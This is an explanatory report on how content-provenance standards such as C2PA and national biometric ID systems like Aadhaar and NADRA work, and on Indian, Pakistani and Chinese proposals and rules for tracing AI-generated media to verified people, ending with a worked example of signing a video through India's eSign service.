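# Linking the provenance of AI-generated and authentic media to national biometric ID systems

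## How content provenance and national biometric IDs work

Content provenance is a record of where a photograph, video or audio clip came from, which tools made or changed it and, sometimes, who was responsible. A national biometric ID system is a government register that ties each person's name and ID number to measurements of the body, usually fingerprints, irises and the face. Technology companies and news organisations developed provenance standards so that audiences could trace a picture to its source, while governments separately built ID registers to pay benefits, run elections and check who was opening a bank account.

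Because AI tools have made convincing fakes easy to produce, some officials and technologists want to connect media provenance records to national biometric IDs, so that an investigator could trace a file to a person whose identity a state has verified. An "identity link" is any arrangement that makes this possible. No country appears to write biometric ID numbers into media files, but partial links exist through SIM cards, user accounts, digital signatures and face searches. Judging these links requires some knowledge of what provenance systems and ID systems each do on their own.

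### What a manifest contains

The main open standard for provenance is Content Credentials, which attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a media file. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025).

An assertion is a statement about the file, such as the camera model or an edit. C2PA defines 20 standard assertions and lets others add their own, but only two must appear in every manifest. One lists the actions that the signer asserts took place, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, ties the manifest to that file.

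The hard binding relies on a hash. A hash function computes a short string of bits from a file of any size, and the common SHA2-256 produces 256 bits. Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. If the manifest holds the hash of a photograph from when it was signed, anyone can recompute the hash later and check whether the two match.

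The claim lists hashes of the assertions so that a single signature can protect them all. Suppose H is the hash function, F is the content of the file and A₁, …, Aₙ are the assertions, where A₁ is the hard binding and contains H(F). The claim C contains H(A₁), …, H(Aₙ), and the signing device or program computes a signature S from C with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that S belongs to C. If somebody alters the content, its hash no longer matches the H(F) in A₁. If they alter an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in C, and if they alter C, S is no longer valid.

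A public key does not identify its holder, so the manifest also carries a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority attests that the key belongs to a given holder. The certificate uses the X.509 format, which web browsers also use to check that a bank's site is genuine. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities that may issue certificates for provenance, and an authority must meet C2PA's certificate policy to join the list.

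C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes an everyday case in which someone takes a photograph with a phone that supports the standard. The phone creates assertions that contain information about itself, a thumbnail and hashes. It lists these assertions in a claim, signs the claim and embeds the resulting manifest in the JPEG. If the owner later edits the picture in a program that also supports the standard, the program adds its own manifest and records the original as an ingredient, so a history builds up. Generative AI tools can sign their output in the same way. A field for the type of source then marks the file as AI-made, and the manifest may include the prompt.

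### What a check can establish

A program called a validator checks a file's provenance for the viewer. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), the validator looks for a signed manifest in the file, confirms that the signer has a valid certificate that appears on a trust list, and compares the file's hash with the hash in the manifest. The trust list matters because anyone can generate a key and write a certificate for it. C2PA therefore distinguishes a "valid" manifest, which has passed the technical checks, from a "trusted" one, whose signer's certificate also traces back to a listed authority.

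Passing validation shows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed the protected parts of the file and its record since then. It does not show that the signed assertions were true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how a manifest that claims human authorship can pass validation on an AI-generated image. C2PA does not dispute this. Its position is that viewers learn who signed and then decide how far to believe them.

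*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the C2PA standard, concludes that versions 2.2 to 2.4 fail to meet the standard's own security goals. One cause is that an issuer can revoke the certificate of a stolen or misused key, but the specification does not require validators to check for revocation. For example, Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one conforming validator still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither displayed the revocation.

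Signatures can also leave some of a file's data unprotected or stop validating over time. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the GPS location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without triggering a warning in the validator they used, because the phone stores location data in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. They could also replace the trusted time-stamp on a signed image. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot programme validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

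C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since a live query can reveal to the certificate authority whose work somebody is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that published lists of revoked certificates would protect viewers better, but C2PA forbids those lists because it says they take too long to download. To deal with certificate expiry, the specification lets a signer add a trusted time-stamp before the certificate runs out, though an offline camera cannot do this at the moment of capture. Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel phone include some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

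Revoked keys are probably the most serious problem for an identity link. A forger who steals a camera's key today can make a fake appear to come from that camera. If the key belonged to a named person, the same theft would put that person's name on the forgery, backed by a cryptographic signature.

### The signer is usually a tool

C2PA's trust model is based on the identity of the signer, which is whatever holds the private key. This is usually a camera, an editing program or the cloud service behind an AI model, rather than a person. Someone who inspects a phone photograph may therefore learn the make of the phone but nothing about its owner. Version 2.0 of the specification, from January 2024, moved further in this direction. Its new default trust list covers certificates for hardware and software, and it removed identified humans from the metadata of assertions.

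C2PA's public guide explains that, for privacy reasons, the core specification does not directly address the identity of people or organisations. In one of the guide's examples, a human rights worker films police violence at a protest. An organisation redacts the information about her before using the footage, and the Content Credential still verifies. A person who wants to sign by name can use a separate extension, Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, in which a credential holder signs a list of the file's assertions. A state-verified identity could be included in a manifest this way, but the standard does not require it.

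### Watermarks, and what a missing record means

A manifest is stored alongside the picture data, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot copies only the pixels, platforms can drop the manifest when they re-encode uploads, and anyone can deliberately remove it.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself. An encoder changes the pixels or sound too slightly for most people to notice, and a matching decoder recovers the signal. A watermark can hold only a little information, so it usually carries a reference number that leads to a fuller record on a server. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes this as the best use of a watermark, because the watermark need only survive long enough to reconnect a file with its lost manifest. The number could also point to a user's account, which would make the watermark one way to link content to an identity.

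The developer decides who can read a watermark. Young and colleagues describe private watermarks, which only a limited group can decode; restricted ones, whose decoder goes to trusted parties such as journalists or platforms; and public ones. If the decoder is public, an attacker can keep altering an image and testing it until the watermark disappears.

Watermarks are also weaker evidence than signed manifests. Detecting one is a statistical judgement, and a forger may be able to copy a watermark onto another picture. Sophisticated attackers can remove even the most robust watermarks. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) singles out editing with diffusion models, AI image generators that build a picture by removing noise, as a stress test for any signal hidden in the content.

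Combining the two methods helps, within limits. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (here, codes computed from a file's appearance to find near-copies in a database). Only 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash, or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. If the watermark leads to a manifest but the hashes don't match, somebody has probably edited the file, and they advise against showing that result to the public at all.

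Most files today have no provenance record, and Young and colleagues expect this to remain true until more tools adopt C2PA. The camera may be old, a messaging app may have dropped the manifest, or a forger may have removed it, and a viewer cannot tell which from the file alone. C2PA therefore advises people to assume nothing about a file's trustworthiness merely because it lacks Content Credentials. Young and colleagues warn that as records become common, audiences may still grow suspicious of anything without one, including genuine footage of atrocities that a bystander shot on an ordinary phone.

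### Enrolment, authentication and identification

To enrol someone in a biometric ID system, an official records their name, date of birth and similar details, photographs their face, and scans their fingerprints and often their irises. Software reduces each image to a template, a compact numerical description that a computer can compare with others. The authority stores the templates in a central database.

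Before issuing an ID number, the authority checks whether the applicant already has one under another name. Software compares the applicant's biometric templates with those of everyone on the register, and a close match holds up the application. This step, called deduplication, allows a government to promise one number per person.

Once people have enrolled, the system can perform authentication and identification. Authentication checks whether a person is who they claim to be. For example, a customer gives an ID number and scans a finger, and the system compares the fingerprint with the single record stored under that number. Identification searches the whole database to find the owner of an unknown fingerprint or face.

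A match from authentication is much more reliable than a match from identification. Authentication makes one comparison, so if the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, an impostor succeeds with probability f. Identification compares a person with all N people on the register, so it returns about N × f wrong people on average. For illustration, if f were one in a million, an impostor at a bank would almost never get through, but a search of India's register of 1.43 billion records would return around 1,430 innocent people. Operators can lower f by combining all ten fingerprints and both irises, as they can at enrolment, but an investigator with a few frames of video has only one face to search with, perhaps badly lit.

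Removing duplicates from a national biometric ID system requires searching the records of everyone enrolled. A country that does this has already built much of what it needs to identify people, even if its agencies and banks only use the system for authentication.

Authentication does not have to involve the body. *Comparative Analysis of Technical and Legal Frameworks* (Naghmouchi, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) sorts the evidence into things a person knows, such as a password, things a person owns, such as a key or a token, and things a person is, such as a fingerprint or a face. A one-time password sent to a phone is evidence of ownership. It shows that someone had the registered phone at that moment, but that person may be a relative or a thief.

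### Aadhaar and NADRA

India's Aadhaar is the largest system of this kind. An authority known as UIDAI gives each enrolled resident a 12-digit number tied to their fingerprints, irises and face. ID4Africa's *Identity & Digital Frontiers*, a presentation of Aadhaar's figures, reports that 1.43 billion numbers have been generated, which is not quite the same as the number of living holders. The system handles about 90 million authentications a day, with a peak of 131 million.

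Biometric checks, by fingerprint, iris or face, made up 62% of all Aadhaar authentications from the system's start to 31 March 2026. Face authentication has grown quickly, by an average of 310% a year. One-time passwords accounted for 19% of authentications, and demographic checks, which compare details such as a name and date of birth with the record, for the other 19%. Because 38% of authentications involved no biometric check, the phrase "Aadhaar-verified" does not by itself show how strong the check was.

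An ordinary Aadhaar authentication returns a yes or a no. Banks and phone companies must also check customers against official documents, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC), and a related service called e-KYC lets them obtain the verified details from Aadhaar electronically. It handles about 14 million transactions a day. The presentation lists 660 organisations connected to Aadhaar authentication: 83 in the central government, 266 in the states and 311 others, including banks, insurers and telecom companies. After an e-KYC check, a private company holds a state-verified name alongside a phone number or an account, and several of the partial identity links start from that record.

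Pakistan's National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA), founded in 2000, runs the country's register. More than 200 million people have registered, according to UNDP's *From Registration to Trust* (2026). Citizens receive a computerised national identity card (CNIC), and since March 2025 they can also carry a digital version in a phone app. According to Nationality For All's *Pakistan* (2025), enrolment involves an iris scan, fingerprints and a high-resolution photograph for facial recognition, and staff in remote areas can collect all three with a single portable unit.

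NADRA's system differs from Aadhaar in two ways that matter for linking media to identity. Unlike an Aadhaar number, the CNIC is proof of citizenship. NADRA also registers each person within a family tree, so a match in its database identifies the person's relatives as well, and officials who doubt one entry in a tree can block a card because of it.

In December 2025 Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that Pakistan now legally recognises facial photographs and iris scans as biometric identifiers for its national and digital identity system. The government approved further amendments to the identity card rules in February 2026. NADRA was collecting both kinds of image before then. The legal change is relevant to media provenance because the face is the biometric that most often appears in photographs and videos.

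### A fake video of a minister

Suppose a fake video spreads on a Friday evening in which a finance minister announces that banks will stop withdrawals over the weekend. Investigators would want to know whether an AI tool produced the video, who posted it, and who made it.

Provenance data can help show whether a clip was made with AI. If a commercial generator made the clip and signed it, a validator can detect this, provided the manifest or a watermark survived sharing through several messaging apps. If the maker used software that adds neither, the check finds nothing, and the ministry has to show in some other way that the announcement never took place. An ID register cannot help determine whether AI was used. A verified name on the file would tell a viewer whom to ask, but that person could still have used AI and denied it.

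An identity link can help answer only questions about people, such as who posted a video and who made it. To find the poster, police would trace the video to an account, then to a phone number or identity check, and then to an entry in the national register. Finding the maker may take much more work. The account holder may have believed and forwarded a clip from a group chat, in which case the register entry would correctly identify them but not the maker. The maker may live in another country or have used a tool under someone else's login.

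## What governments and officials have proposed

Most proposals for connecting media to verified people come from India, where the government has issued advice, rules and drafts on deepfakes since December 2023. The most direct would embed a user identifier in the file. Others would identify only the company whose tool made the file, or would verify the people behind social media accounts without marking the files. China already enforces a combination of these measures. Pakistan has a large biometric register, run by NADRA, but appears to have no official proposal to link media provenance to it.

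### The advisories of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online companies an advisory that came closer to an identity link than anything it has published since. The advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), addressed "intermediaries", the Indian legal term for companies that receive, store or transmit other people's information, such as social networks, search engines, web hosts and telecom companies. If a company's software could produce synthetic text, sound or pictures that might be used as misinformation or a deepfake, MeitY advised the company to label the output or embed a "permanent unique metadata or identifier" in it.

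The advisory said the identifier should show that the company's system had made or modified the content, or identify "the user of the software", the company, and the "creator or first originator" of the deepfake. Because MeitY used "or" in one place and "and" in another, a company could argue that naming its own tool was enough. Lexplosion (2024), a compliance firm that summarised the advisory for clients, read it more strictly and said the identifier should reveal the tool, the user and the first originator.

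The advisory did not mention Aadhaar or any other ID. Even on the strict reading, the identifier would have been a code that the company could match to an account. If someone had signed up for a video generator with only an email address, the company's records would have led only to that address. MeitY also asked for more permanence than either metadata or watermarks can provide.

MeitY's stated reason was that companies were failing in their existing duties to keep unlawful content off their services. *MEITY Advisory* (Chauhan, Avasarala and Singh, 2024), by three lawyers at an Indian firm, adds that the ministry wanted to limit the threat deepfakes posed to users and to the integrity of elections. India's general election began the following month.

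The ministry replaced the advisory after two weeks. The first version had also told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users, and to report on their compliance within 15 days. The 15 March version dropped both demands and reworded the identifier clause. The label now had to show that the content was synthetic and that the company's system had produced it, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). If a user changed the content, the metadata should make it possible to identify the user or computer responsible.

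It is not clear how much this rewording narrowed the link. Chauhan and colleagues write that the first version was aimed at the originator of the information and the second at whoever modified it, but they also read the second version as still calling for metadata that can pinpoint an originator. They connect it to an older rule, described in a government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that requires large social media companies to help police find the first originator of certain messages. The advisory extended a similar expectation to intermediaries of every size, although MeitY addressed the letter to eight services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and ShareChat.

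Neither version of the advisory changed the law, since MeitY amended no rules and the identifier clause used the word "advised". The advisory still put pressure on companies through "safe harbour", an intermediary's immunity from liability for what its users post. A company keeps this immunity only while it carries out the due diligence that Indian law requires, and MeitY presented the advisory as an account of that due diligence. Few large companies would want to risk a court ruling that a part they had ignored was required.

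Draft amendments from spring 2026 would give advice of this kind more force. Amnesty International's *Proposed changes to digital media regulation would facilitate abusive powers* (2026) warns that intermediaries would have to follow administrative orders issued outside the legislative process to keep their immunity. If the government adopts the draft and the final wording covers advisories, MeitY could make a user identifier effectively compulsory without a new rule. Aakar Patel, chair of Amnesty's Indian board, said the amendments would turn platforms into "enforcement arms of the state".

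### Immutable identities

In January 2025 a subcommittee that MeitY had set up to advise on AI governance made a broader and much less specific proposal. According to Mondaq (2025), a legal news service, the subcommittee thought that traditional "command-and-control" regulation could not keep up with AI, so software should do some of the monitoring. One suggestion was to adapt "consent artifacts", the machine-readable records that MeitY's Electronic Consent Framework uses to document what data a person has agreed to share. A tool of this kind could assign "immutable identities" to participants in the AI industry to track their activities and establish a chain of liability.

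The subcommittee's list of participants includes the people whose data goes into a model, its developers, the companies that build apps on it, and end users, including ordinary citizens. For example, one company might train an image model, another might put it in a phone app, and a customer might use the app to fake a photograph of a riot. If all three had fixed identities and the system recorded each step, an investigator could see who did what. The subcommittee also proposed watermarking the inputs and outputs of AI tools, which would help make the media itself traceable.

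A fixed identity would reveal more than a separate number for each file. With separate numbers, a person who finds two pictures cannot tell whether the same user made them unless the company discloses it. If both pictures carried the same lasting identity, anyone able to read it could link them to each other and to everything else the user had made. An anonymous writer could then be identified in all her work because of a single file that carried her name.

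The subcommittee's main reason was that nobody can reliably assign responsibility for harm while data, models and actors remain untraceable. It also recommended periodic reviews of automated tools to protect free speech and privacy. As Mondaq describes it, the proposal did not specify who would issue the identities, whether they would depend on Aadhaar, or who could look them up. MeitY published the report for public consultation, so it had no legal force.

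### The rules of February 2026

The rules India eventually adopted identify the platform, not the user. MeitY published them on 10 February 2026 as amendments to its Information Technology Rules of 2021, and they took effect ten days later. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real and shows a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to take as genuine. The definition excludes plain text. It also excludes routine edits such as colour correction, noise reduction and subtitles, as long as they don't materially change the meaning, according to *IT Rules 2026* (2026), a summary by the legal publisher SCC Online.

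Intermediaries that offer tools for making synthetic media must use technical measures to block some of it, including sexual abuse material, forged documents and deceptive depictions of real people or events. They must label the rest prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed "permanent metadata or other appropriate technical provenance mechanisms" in it, including a unique identifier. They may not let users remove the label or the metadata.

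The identifier is meant to "identify the computer resource of the intermediary", so a person who inspected a compliant image could learn which service had made it. The rule does not require the metadata to identify the user, and it also omits the first originator mentioned in the 2024 advisory. The company may still keep a private record that matches each identifier to an account.

Large social media companies, defined as those with more than five million registered users in India, must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label the content accordingly before publishing it. The declaration creates a small identity record that shows which account posted the file and what its holder said about it. In *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), the law firm Nishith Desai Associates expects platforms to treat false declarations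 as a breach of their terms, so a user who makes one could lose their account.

The final rules also cover services that let people publish or share synthetic media, whereas the October 2025 draft covered only those that let people create or modify it. Nishith Desai Associates thinks this could bring in messaging apps and cloud storage. But MeitY dropped a proposal that visible labels must cover at least 10% of the content.

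WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) argues that the identifier answers the wrong question. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, wants provenance records to explain how someone made a file, including which parts came from AI. Under the Indian rules, a group that uses an AI tool to subtitle footage of police violence could end up with a platform's identifier on its video and no record of what the AI had changed. (The exemption for accessibility edits should protect plain subtitling, but a group that used AI more heavily, for instance to recreate a scene, would have the problem.)

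WITNESS also objects that MeitY did not require an open standard such as C2PA, or any cryptographic signature. Each company can invent its own format, which other services may be unable to read, and viewers have no dependable way to detect a forged identifier. WITNESS points out that the rules do not prevent the government from making a company match identifiers to user accounts. The ban on removing metadata increases the privacy risk. C2PA lets an organisation redact such information, but the rules would give nobody a lawful way to remove an Indian identifier that exposed a user. The rules also allow a platform to disclose an offending user's identity to a complainant where the law requires it.

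Those objections are strongest where the platform already knows the user's real name, which the rules don't require. A service that asks only for an email address and a nickname can comply fully.

MeitY said it made the amendments because people can now easily make realistic fakes. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on a public information portal, lists the harms that concerned the government as deception, invasion of privacy and threats to "national integrity". It also lists benefits of synthetic media, such as local-language content and assistive technology, which helps explain why MeitY chose to label most of it instead of banning it.

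### Drafts, and reports of drafts

Some news reports from the summer of 2026 give the impression that these rules were still pending. The Week reported that a parliamentary committee on communications and information technology, chaired by Nishikant Dubey, had welcomed draft amendments on deepfakes and urged the government to bring them before Parliament. *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (The New Indian Express, 6 August 2026) likewise described the three-hour limit for removing unlawful content and the mandatory labels as proposals.

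The same day, however, the junior minister Jitin Prasada told the lower house of Parliament that the government had already strengthened the rules and cut the takedown deadline for intermediaries from 36 hours to three, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The official gazette supports his account, since MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), a notice of 26 February, corrects references to criminal statutes in rules that the ministry had published on 10 February. Those rules contain the same definition, labels, metadata and upload checks as the "draft" that the committee welcomed. The most likely explanation is that MeitY wrote its reply to the committee before February and the committee published it months later.

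None of these reports describes adding a user's identity to the metadata. The minister spoke of "traceable metadata", but he said its purpose was to help people recognise synthetic material. Dubey's committee wanted ministries to develop ways to identify and prosecute people who spread AI-generated fake news. It had earlier suggested that the government examine licensing for AI content creators, which would presumably require them to register under their real names.

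MeitY published a new draft on 21 April 2026. It would require AI labels to stay visible throughout a video, according to Mondaq's *The Rising Tide of Deepfakes in India* (2026). This would affect what viewers see but would not help link the file to a named person.

### Verifying the account holder

A government can also require platforms to identify their users, without changing the media files themselves. In March 2026 the Indian Parliament's Committee on the Empowerment of Women recommended "mandatory KYC-based verification" for all social media, dating and gaming platforms. Users would typically have to present a government document such as an Aadhaar card or a tax card. Platforms would repeat the check periodically, keep a warning flag on accounts repeatedly reported for abuse, and face penalties if they failed to protect women and minors.

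ThePrint's *Love in the time of KYC* (2026) reports that the committee based its case on the "menace of fake profiles, impersonation and anonymous harassment". It cited official figures showing that recorded cybercrimes against women rose by nearly 239% between 2017 and 2022. People also filed more than 248,000 complaints concerning women and children on the national cybercrime portal between 2019 and April 2025, and the committee believed stigma kept many others from reporting. It noted that offenders use encrypted apps, virtual phone numbers and virtual private networks (which hide a user's location), so even victims who report a crime may never learn who attacked them.

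India's current rules require large social media companies only to offer users a voluntary way to verify an account with an Indian mobile number. The committee would make verification compulsory and extend it to dating and gaming services that the existing rule does not cover. Neither Google nor Meta publicly opposed the idea when they appeared before the committee in August 2025. The National Human Rights Commission recommended KYC for platform subscribers in a 2023 advisory on child sexual abuse material.

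The committee sent its report to the home ministry and the information and broadcasting ministry, according to NDTV's *Mandatory KYC For Social Media*. Such recommendations do not bind the government, and it does not appear to have adopted this one or published a decision on it. The February rules, which predate the report, do not require KYC for social media users.

UIDAI, the authority behind Aadhaar, has suggested a voluntary version. Its 2026 presentation in ID4Africa's *Identity & Digital Frontiers* includes social media among the uses for a new kind of Aadhaar credential, with the invitation to "verify your social media profile with Aadhaar for a trusted identity badge". The credential is a digitally signed statement that a person keeps in a phone wallet. To issue a badge, the social media app would open the Aadhaar app on the same phone. Once the user approved the request, the platform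 would display the badge next to their profile.

The credentials already exist. The presentation reports 21 million downloads in three months and lists 110 organisations that accept the credentials, none of them identified as a social media company. Holders can reveal some fields and withhold others, so a platform might receive a full name or only confirmation that the account belongs to an Aadhaar holder. How private the badge is depends heavily on which of these UIDAI and the platforms choose.

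UIDAI presents the badge as a source of trust, not a tool for investigators, and the wider plan reflects its worry about fraud. At a summit in February 2026, a UIDAI official named Sabut said that AI had "industrialised" the production of fake voices, faces and biometrics, according to Business Today's *AI has industrialised deception* (2026). A badge would help viewers distinguish a real politician's account from an imitation, but it would appear only on the platform, so a video downloaded from a verified account and forwarded on a messaging app would not carry it.

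In February 2025, Nandan Nilekani, the first chairman of UIDAI and a co-founder of the technology company Infosys, made the loosest suggestion, that Aadhaar could protect people against deepfakes and online fraud because it can confirm that a person is present. TelecomTalk, a trade news site, reports that he had in mind "digital arrest", a scam in which criminals pose as police officers on a video call and frighten the victim into paying.

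Two people on a call could verify each other's identity with Aadhaar face authentication and a liveness check, which confirms that the camera is looking at a real person. A fake police officer would have to refuse, and the refusal would be a warning. The method is mainly a defence against live impersonation. It offers little help with the provenance of recorded media, because the person shown in a clip is not there to authenticate.

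### Pakistan

Pakistan has many of the components it would need to link media provenance to biometric ID. NADRA already has the biometric records, and mobile operators must check customers' fingerprints against them before activating a SIM card. The government also wants a single digital ID for banking, health care and public services. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *Pakistan fast-tracks digital identity as Digital Nation Act takes effect* reported that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called for faster work on the ID. The Digital Nation Pakistan Act of 2025 gives the new Pakistan Digital Authority power over technical standards and data governance, so the authority could set provenance requirements.

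Pakistan does not appear to have officially proposed putting CNIC numbers, or identifiers that lead to them, into media files, and no Pakistani law appears to require people to link their social media accounts to a CNIC. The unified ID is a project for delivering services, and none of its announced aims concern photographs or video. Pakistan still has no data protection law, so there would be few limits on any future link between IDs and media.

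According to Nasir's *Deepfakes and Digital Identity*, Pakistan addresses deepfakes through a 2025 amendment to the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, which made it a crime to intentionally spread information that a person knows, or has reason to believe, is false. The law does not define deepfakes or treat them separately, and Nasir finds that most cases under the amendment have concerned misleading information and hateful content rather than synthetic media. The National AI Policy of 2025 has no precise provisions on deepfakes either.

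Nasir uses "digital identity" to mean a person's face, voice and likeness, not an entry in a register. She recommends that Pakistan borrow from a June 2025 Danish proposal that would let people demand that platforms remove realistic imitations of them. This remedy does not require linking media to an identity system, because the person imitated can prove who they are without anyone identifying the maker. But the maker remains free to post the fake again.

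### China's working system

China requires AI companies to label their output and to know who their users are, but no Chinese rule requires a national ID number inside a media file. Together, the two duties go further than anything in force in India.

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required online services to check users' real identities before letting them publish. In January 2023, regulations on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, extended this duty to generative tools. Providers must verify users through a mobile number, an ID card number or the state's network identity service before letting them publish. A mobile number is enough because Chinese phone companies check identity documents when they sell SIM cards.

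China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued them jointly with the public security ministry, the industry ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Providers must add a visible or audible label, such as a caption on a video. They must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, stating that the content is synthetic and giving the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The regulators encourage watermarks but do not require them.

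Social media platforms must check each uploaded file for the hidden label. If a platform finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform marks it as possibly synthetic. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected. In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and a second reference number to the metadata, so a file can carry one number from the company that generated it and another from the company that first distributed it.

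A user, such as a film studio, may ask for output without the visible label. The provider can agree once the user accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but it must then keep information about who received the file, and related logs, for at least six months. The exemption applies only to the visible label.

If a fake video of an explosion at a chemical plant spread on a Chinese platform, police could read the provider's code and the reference number from the metadata and ask the provider which account had produced the video. The account would lead to a verified phone number or ID card. This works only if the metadata has survived and the provider can match the reference number to an account. The Measures do not expressly require the reference number to identify a user, although the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months. The Measures also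 prohibit people from maliciously deleting or forging labels, but this will not stop someone who runs an open-source model on a home computer and never adds a label.

The national network identity service, whose rules took effect on 15 July 2025, lets the state, instead of each platform, hold users' real names. A person applies with an identity document and receives a "network number", a string of letters and digits that contains no readable personal information, and a matching digital certificate. When they sign up to a platform, the state service confirms that they are a verified person. The platform is then barred from asking for their name or ID number unless another law requires it or the user agrees. Participation is voluntary, but a user who declines must still verify their identity another way.

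The Chinese authorities say the labels are meant to curb false information and clarify who is responsible for marking AI content. They present the identity service as a privacy measure because fewer companies would collect copies of people's ID details. This does protect privacy, since a platform cannot leak an ID number it never had. However, a single state service can connect one person's accounts on many platforms, which no platform could do alone.

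India's 2026 identifier serves roughly the same purpose as the Chinese provider code and reference number. The main difference is that Indian services do not have to know their users' names. If India adopted the women's committee's recommendation on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, platforms would hold both an identifier for the file and a verified identity for the account. India would then have most of the Chinese arrangement without embedding Aadhaar details in the file.

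The table lists the Indian and Chinese measures roughly from the tightest link to the loosest.

| Measure | What goes on record | Who holds the name | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY advisory, 1 March 2024 | An identifier in the file that could lead to the user and first originator | The company, if it has checked | Advice; replaced after two weeks |
| MeitY advisory, 15 March 2024 | An identifier for the company's system, and for any user or computer that changes the file | The company, if it has checked | Advice |
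| Subcommittee report, January 2025 | A fixed identity for each participant; watermarks on inputs and outputs | Not settled | Idea, published for consultation |
| China's labelling measures, 2025 | Provider's code and reference number in the file; logs on users who receive output without a visible label | The AI company or platform, or the state identity service | Law |
| India's amended IT Rules, February 2026 | An identifier for the company's system | The company, if it has checked | Law |
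| China's network identity service, 2025 | A network number for the person; nothing in the file | The state | Law; voluntary for users |
| Women's committee report, March 2026 | A verified identity for each account; nothing in the file | The platform, or a firm that checks documents for it | Recommendation |
| UIDAI's profile badge, 2026 | A badge on the account; nothing in the file | UIDAI, and the platform if the user shares it | Plan |
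| Nilekani's suggestion, February 2025 | A live check that a person is present; nothing in the file | UIDAI | Idea |

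## Signing media with a state-verified identity

India already runs much of the technology needed to put a person's verified name into a media file. Its eSign service lets people sign documents online after an Aadhaar check, and the same kind of signature could go into a video's manifest. No product appears to do this, so the example below uses an imaginary journalist and takes its steps from official eSign documents and the published provenance standards.

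### How eSign works

Most digital signatures depend on a private key that the signer has to guard for years. The Controller of Certifying Authorities' *eSign API Specifications* (2019) attributes the slow spread of digital signatures in India to the cost of checking identities and storing keys securely. The Controller is the office in the IT ministry that licenses certifying authorities, the companies that issue signature certificates.

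The government introduced eSign in 2015 to remove both costs. The service takes the signer's verified details from an existing identity check, creates a private key for one signature, then destroys it. A bank or government department builds eSign into its app. The app sends each request to an eSign provider, which must be a licensed certifying authority, and UIDAI confirms the signer's identity. People can also use a UIDAI-signed file of their Aadhaar details to register an account with a certifying authority, then approve each signature with a PIN and a one-time password.

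Signatures made with India's Aadhaar eSign service are legally valid, according to *Electronic Signatures (eSign service)*, a set of answers from IP India, the country's patent and trademark office. Adobe, whose photo software writes Content Credentials, already offers Aadhaar eSign for documents.

### A journalist's video

Suppose a freelance journalist, Meera Joshi, films police clearing street traders from a market and wants to publish the clip under her verified name. The sequence below follows version 3.0 of the eSign specification, which covers people with registered accounts, except that Meera uses a live Aadhaar check, which the 2.x versions handle. As before, F is the file's content and H is the hash function.

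1. Meera's app computes H(F) and stores it in the hard binding, assertion A₁. Other assertions, up to Aₙ, might record the camera and any edits.
2. The app writes a short statement, P, for her to sign. P lists H(A₁), …, H(Aₙ) and can give her role, such as creator or editor. The app then computes d = H(P).
3. The app sends d to an eSign provider in a request that it signs with its own key. The request includes a description of up to 50 characters and a link where the signer can open the document.
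4. The provider asks Meera for her consent and for a fingerprint, an iris scan or a one-time password. If the check succeeds, UIDAI sends the provider her name, address, photograph and other details, with a "response code" that identifies this authentication.
5. The provider creates a new key pair inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for handling keys. A certifying authority then issues a certificate that contains the public key, Meera's name and the response code.
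6. The provider signs d with the private key, destroys the key, and returns the signature and the certificate to the app.
7. The app packs P, the signature and the certificate into one more assertion, I. It adds H(I) to the manifest's claim, signs the claim with the app's own key and embeds the manifest in the video.

The eSign provider doesn't need to handle the video, because the chain of hashes ties Meera's signature to it. If someone changes one frame, her signature no longer matches the video.

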